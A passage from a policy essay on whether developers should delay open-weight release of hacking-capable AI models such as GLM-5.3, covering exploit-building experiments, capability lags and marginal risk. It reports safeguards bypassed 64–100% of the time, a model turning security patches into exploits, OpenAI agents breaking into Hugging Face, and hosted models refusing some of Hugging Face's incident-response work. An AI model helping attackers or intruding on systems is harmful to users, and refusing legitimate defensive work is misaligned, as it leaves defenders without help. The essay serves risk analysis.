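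These figures count discoveries, not fixes that users have installed. People who report flaws normally give the maker 90 days before they publish. Makers who heard from Glasswing partners in April or May had that long before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Two weeks is far too short by that standard, although some makers may have had longer because Z.ai's partners had found their flaws before the announcement.

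The two weeks also did little for GLM-5.3's safeguards. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the weights when someone downloads them. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's attack scenarios. If Z.ai was waiting to make the weights safe to publish, it published them without having done so.

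Epoch AI, a research group, ran the experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Such attacks exploit the "patch gap", the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that this once took considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading hosted model.

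GLM-5.3 succeeded against every Firefox version released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. Each attack used $1,000 of computing, but a first-time attacker would need to spend more, because Epoch had already spent over $100,000 on preliminary tests and a realistic environment. An attacker would pay most of that set-up cost only once. The requests triggered no safeguards at any provider, including Z.ai's own service.

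Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. Still, the failure suggests that defenders can make attacks harder without controlling the model. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

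The experiment shows a problem with giving defenders early access. Programmes like Glasswing lead to more fixes, and each published fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. The head start helps only if the fixes reach users quickly.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how quickly. Suppose a maker sends updates every *T* days, publishes fixes at random times in between, and has users who update at once. If an attacker needs *a* days to build an attack, users are exposed for an average of

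(*T* − *a*)² / 2*T*

days per fix. With *a* = 2, monthly updates (*T* = 28) leave users exposed for about 12 days, and weekly updates for about 1.8. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, weekly updates leave them exposed for 3 days.

Firefox and Chrome now send updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They also recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out. That would close the gap completely in this calculation, though AI models are getting better at working out a fix from the finished program.

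Waiting therefore improved defences in 2026, but not automatically. The five months after April gave defenders time to find a great many flaws. Whether users were safer by August depended on how fast thousands of software makers worked, which Anthropic could not control.

### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic's lead over open-weight models lasted a little under five months, which other measurements suggest was fairly typical. A capability lag is the time between a hosted model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers usually estimate it by finding the older hosted model with scores closest to the open-weight model's.

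AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and hosted models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall from trouble sustaining a long task rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

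Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. CAISI (2026) used its own set of benchmarks to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Source | Ability and models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
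| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, earlier average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |

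The longer lags on private benchmarks are probably more reliable, since developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test. The lag also varies by subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a December model in general ability but a February model in hacking. A developer worried about hacking should therefore expect less time than a general index suggests.

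A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. When models improve quickly, four months can separate a model that can't complete an attack from one that usually can. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These lags roughly limit what one developer can achieve by holding back. The developer of the best hosted model has perhaps four to eight months before an open-weight model catches up. An open-weight developer with close rivals has less time. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, about ten weeks after Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3. Based on early benchmark data, Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3's weights, open access to this level of ability would probably have come about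 ten weeks later.

The chance that someone else would release an equivalent, *r* in the option-value example, was close to 1 over five months. The delay could therefore help only by giving defenders time to reduce the harm *H*, not through anything Anthropic learned about its own model.

Other developers may also respond to a delay. Z.ai's announcement could make it more normal for Chinese companies to test before publishing, but it could equally give a rival a chance to win users by publishing first. If five developers could each publish an equivalent model, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, there is only a 33% chance that all five will. An equivalent model becomes available as soon as the least cautious developer publishes. A rule that covered all five would help, but most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, and a rule in one country wouldn't bind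 developers in another.

In June, Lawfare went further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to prepare for a world where everyone runs something like Mythos 5 on a desk. This is plausible as a long-term forecast, although a model the size of GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, needs far more than an ordinary desktop computer. But if the ability will spread anyway, the months before it does matter more, because defenders can't get them back later.

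### Whether an open Mythos in April would have been tolerable

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. Lambert expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a new kind of disaster. The evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet little seemed to have changed. Blanco likewise reports that by then nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

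The argument was a response to specific warnings. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Anthropic had warned that the effects could be severe if such abilities spread. If GLM-5.3 has those abilities, these warnings imply that something very bad should follow its release.

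Later in October, a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, became public. People nicknamed the disclosures "Black October". News of a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. On 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited the claim. Lambert largely stood by it, but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert also thought the earlier post should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

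Two of Lambert's points hold up well. The first is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch's Firefox experiment, the attacker would still have had to get people to visit a particular website. The second is that a surge in disclosed flaws can mean defenders are at work, since someone has to find and report a flaw before anyone can fix it. Lambert saw reports of strained incident responders as a sign that the system was working.

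The comparison between April and September is weak because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. If the autumn was calmer than people had feared, the defenders' work may be part of the reason, in which case the calm is evidence for the delay. Nobody can test what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been public in April. Lambert's evidence is much stronger against the claim that GLM-5.3 would cause an immediate collapse than for the claim that releasing Mythos's weights five months earlier would have been harmless.

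A month without attributed attacks is decent evidence that no catastrophe has happened, but poor evidence about thefts and extortion, which are harder to trace to a model.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, reached almost the opposite view from Lambert's about an earlier and weaker model. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime, so a model can matter without being brilliant at finding flaws. A private AI agent that helps with many stages of an attack could let one criminal supervise a team of hacking agents, with nobody able to watch or ban them. If Saxe is right, the leap from GLM-5.2 to Mythos-level ability matters less than whether criminals can run a competent agent privately, which became possible in June.

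Security researchers interviewed for Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) worried that GLM-5.2 made attacks cheaper. After GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with those models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

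Lambert and Brockman both expect an acceleration. They disagree mostly about how large it will be and whether the software industry can keep up, and a few months of public reports aren't enough to settle either question. On present evidence, an open Mythos in April would probably not have been a catastrophe, but it would have removed most of the defenders' head start, which is a substantial loss.

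### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A common objection to holding back is that a new model adds little to what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology such as search engines, given existing defences. It concluded that the research at the time was mostly insufficient to measure that risk. The proposal was a useful correction to studies that showed a model giving dangerous answers without checking whether the same answers were easy to find elsewhere.

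The objection has some support in cybersecurity. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without Mythos can already find many of the flaws it finds. The security company Aisle said that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests.

An open model that can do only what experts already can may add little risk from state intelligence services but a lot from petty criminals, for whom the ability may be new. For example, few attackers could turn a published fix into a working attack before users received the update, until open models could do it for them. GLM-5.3 did this in two days or less in a setup that Epoch designed to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

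The result also depends on what one compares the model with. On ExploitBench, open-weight models scored 24% in June (GLM-5.2), 32% in July (Kimi K3) and 54% in August (GLM-5.3):

- Compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 added 8 points.
- Compared with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 added 22 points.
- Compared with the best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.3 added 30 points.
- Compared with Mythos 5, a hosted model that scored 78%, GLM-5.3 added nothing.

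The comparison with Mythos 5 is misleading for most attackers, because Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work. For someone who can't register, the relevant baseline is the best model they can run unsupervised.

Choosing between the last open release and an earlier fixed date as the baseline is harder. A fixed baseline keeps many small steps from adding up unnoticed, but it can overstate what one developer's restraint achieves. Suppose open models already score 54% and a developer has one that scores 57%. Withholding it keeps only 3 points from attackers, even if models have improved by much more than that since a fixed baseline set in June.

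The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. A developer that wants to know what its own delay will change should use the best model already available as its baseline. A government considering a limit for all developers should use a fixed date, because a government can affect the whole series of releases.

### Defenders who need open weights

When a developer delays a release, defenders go without a model they could use. Hugging Face, for example, needed a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its July break-in after commercial American models refused some of the work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that many companies also have source code, logs and vulnerability reports that they can't send outside their own systems. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese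 Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

Price matters to defenders as well, since a small software project may have thousands of files to check and no security budget. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and attackers get the same savings.

Vetted access can meet part of this need. Anthropic and OpenAI could give approved incident responders versions of their models that don't refuse to read malicious code, and Hugging Face would surely have qualified. Vetted access works less well for a hospital in a country the developer doesn't serve, or for a volunteer who maintains a small software library. These defenders may never be approved, even though attackers can reach their systems as easily as anyone else's.

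How much a delay harms these defenders depends heavily on its length and on what they already have. Hugging Face investigated its break-in weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so an older open model was good enough. Older models stay available during a delay, so a two-week delay does defenders very little harm. A year's delay would leave them with much weaker tools than the best hosted models, and attackers who had bought or stolen access to a hosted model might then have the advantage.

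Open release also helps some people more than others. Large software makers with Glasswing access gained little from GLM-5.3's weights because they already had something at least as good. Attackers whom Anthropic and OpenAI would ban gained a great deal, as did defenders outside the programmes. Ament and colleagues do not say which effect is larger overall. The best use of a delay may be to give more of these defenders access before it ends, so that fewer depend on the release.

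### Concentrated power can also be hard to reverse

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but withholding them may close off other choices. While only Anthropic had Mythos Preview, the company decided which organisations could use it to protect themselves. The US government then sent a letter in June 2026 that cut off every user of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Cyber Security News reports that the Trump administration treats such models as national security assets. Foreign companies that relied on either model learned that a government they had no say in could end their access.

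Waiting can also have irreversible effects, because power of this kind can grow. A company with the best model earns more, buys more chips and trains a better model. Its customers build their products around its service, and regulators come to depend on its expertise. A government with exclusive use of a powerful hacking model could spy on its opponents and make itself harder to remove. Publishing the weights years later wouldn't bring back the competitors that had closed or undo what the government had done.

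The option-value example leaves out any lasting political or economic damage from the delay itself. Waiting came out ahead by 6 units in that example, so if the damage were worth more than 6, the developer should publish at once. Nobody has a good way to measure this damage, but leaving it out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it is zero.

The objection is much stronger against a permanent policy of keeping every capable model closed than against a delay of a few months. A competitor that gets equivalent weights four months late loses some business but can usually still compete. However, temporary delays could become routine. If the leading developers always keep their newest models to themselves, everyone else stays several months behind, and those months matter more as progress speeds up.

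Open weights also spread power less evenly than their supporters sometimes suggest. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but organisations with more chips can fine-tune it more extensively and run more copies. Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that American companies have the most chips and data so far. A release makes a small firm less dependent on its supplier, but it doesn't make the firm as powerful as a large one. It also gives the same weights to authoritarian governments, which may have many more chips than the dissidents they pursue.

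Some of the concentration comes from who controls access, which developers and governments can change without releasing the weights. An independent body could choose the early partners, including some from countries and sectors that the developer would overlook. A developer could also commit to a public review of each restriction after, say, three months. It should not promise an outcome in advance, so that attackers have no release date to wait for. If it keeps the weights closed longer, it would have to say what it still expects to learn or which defences aren't ready.
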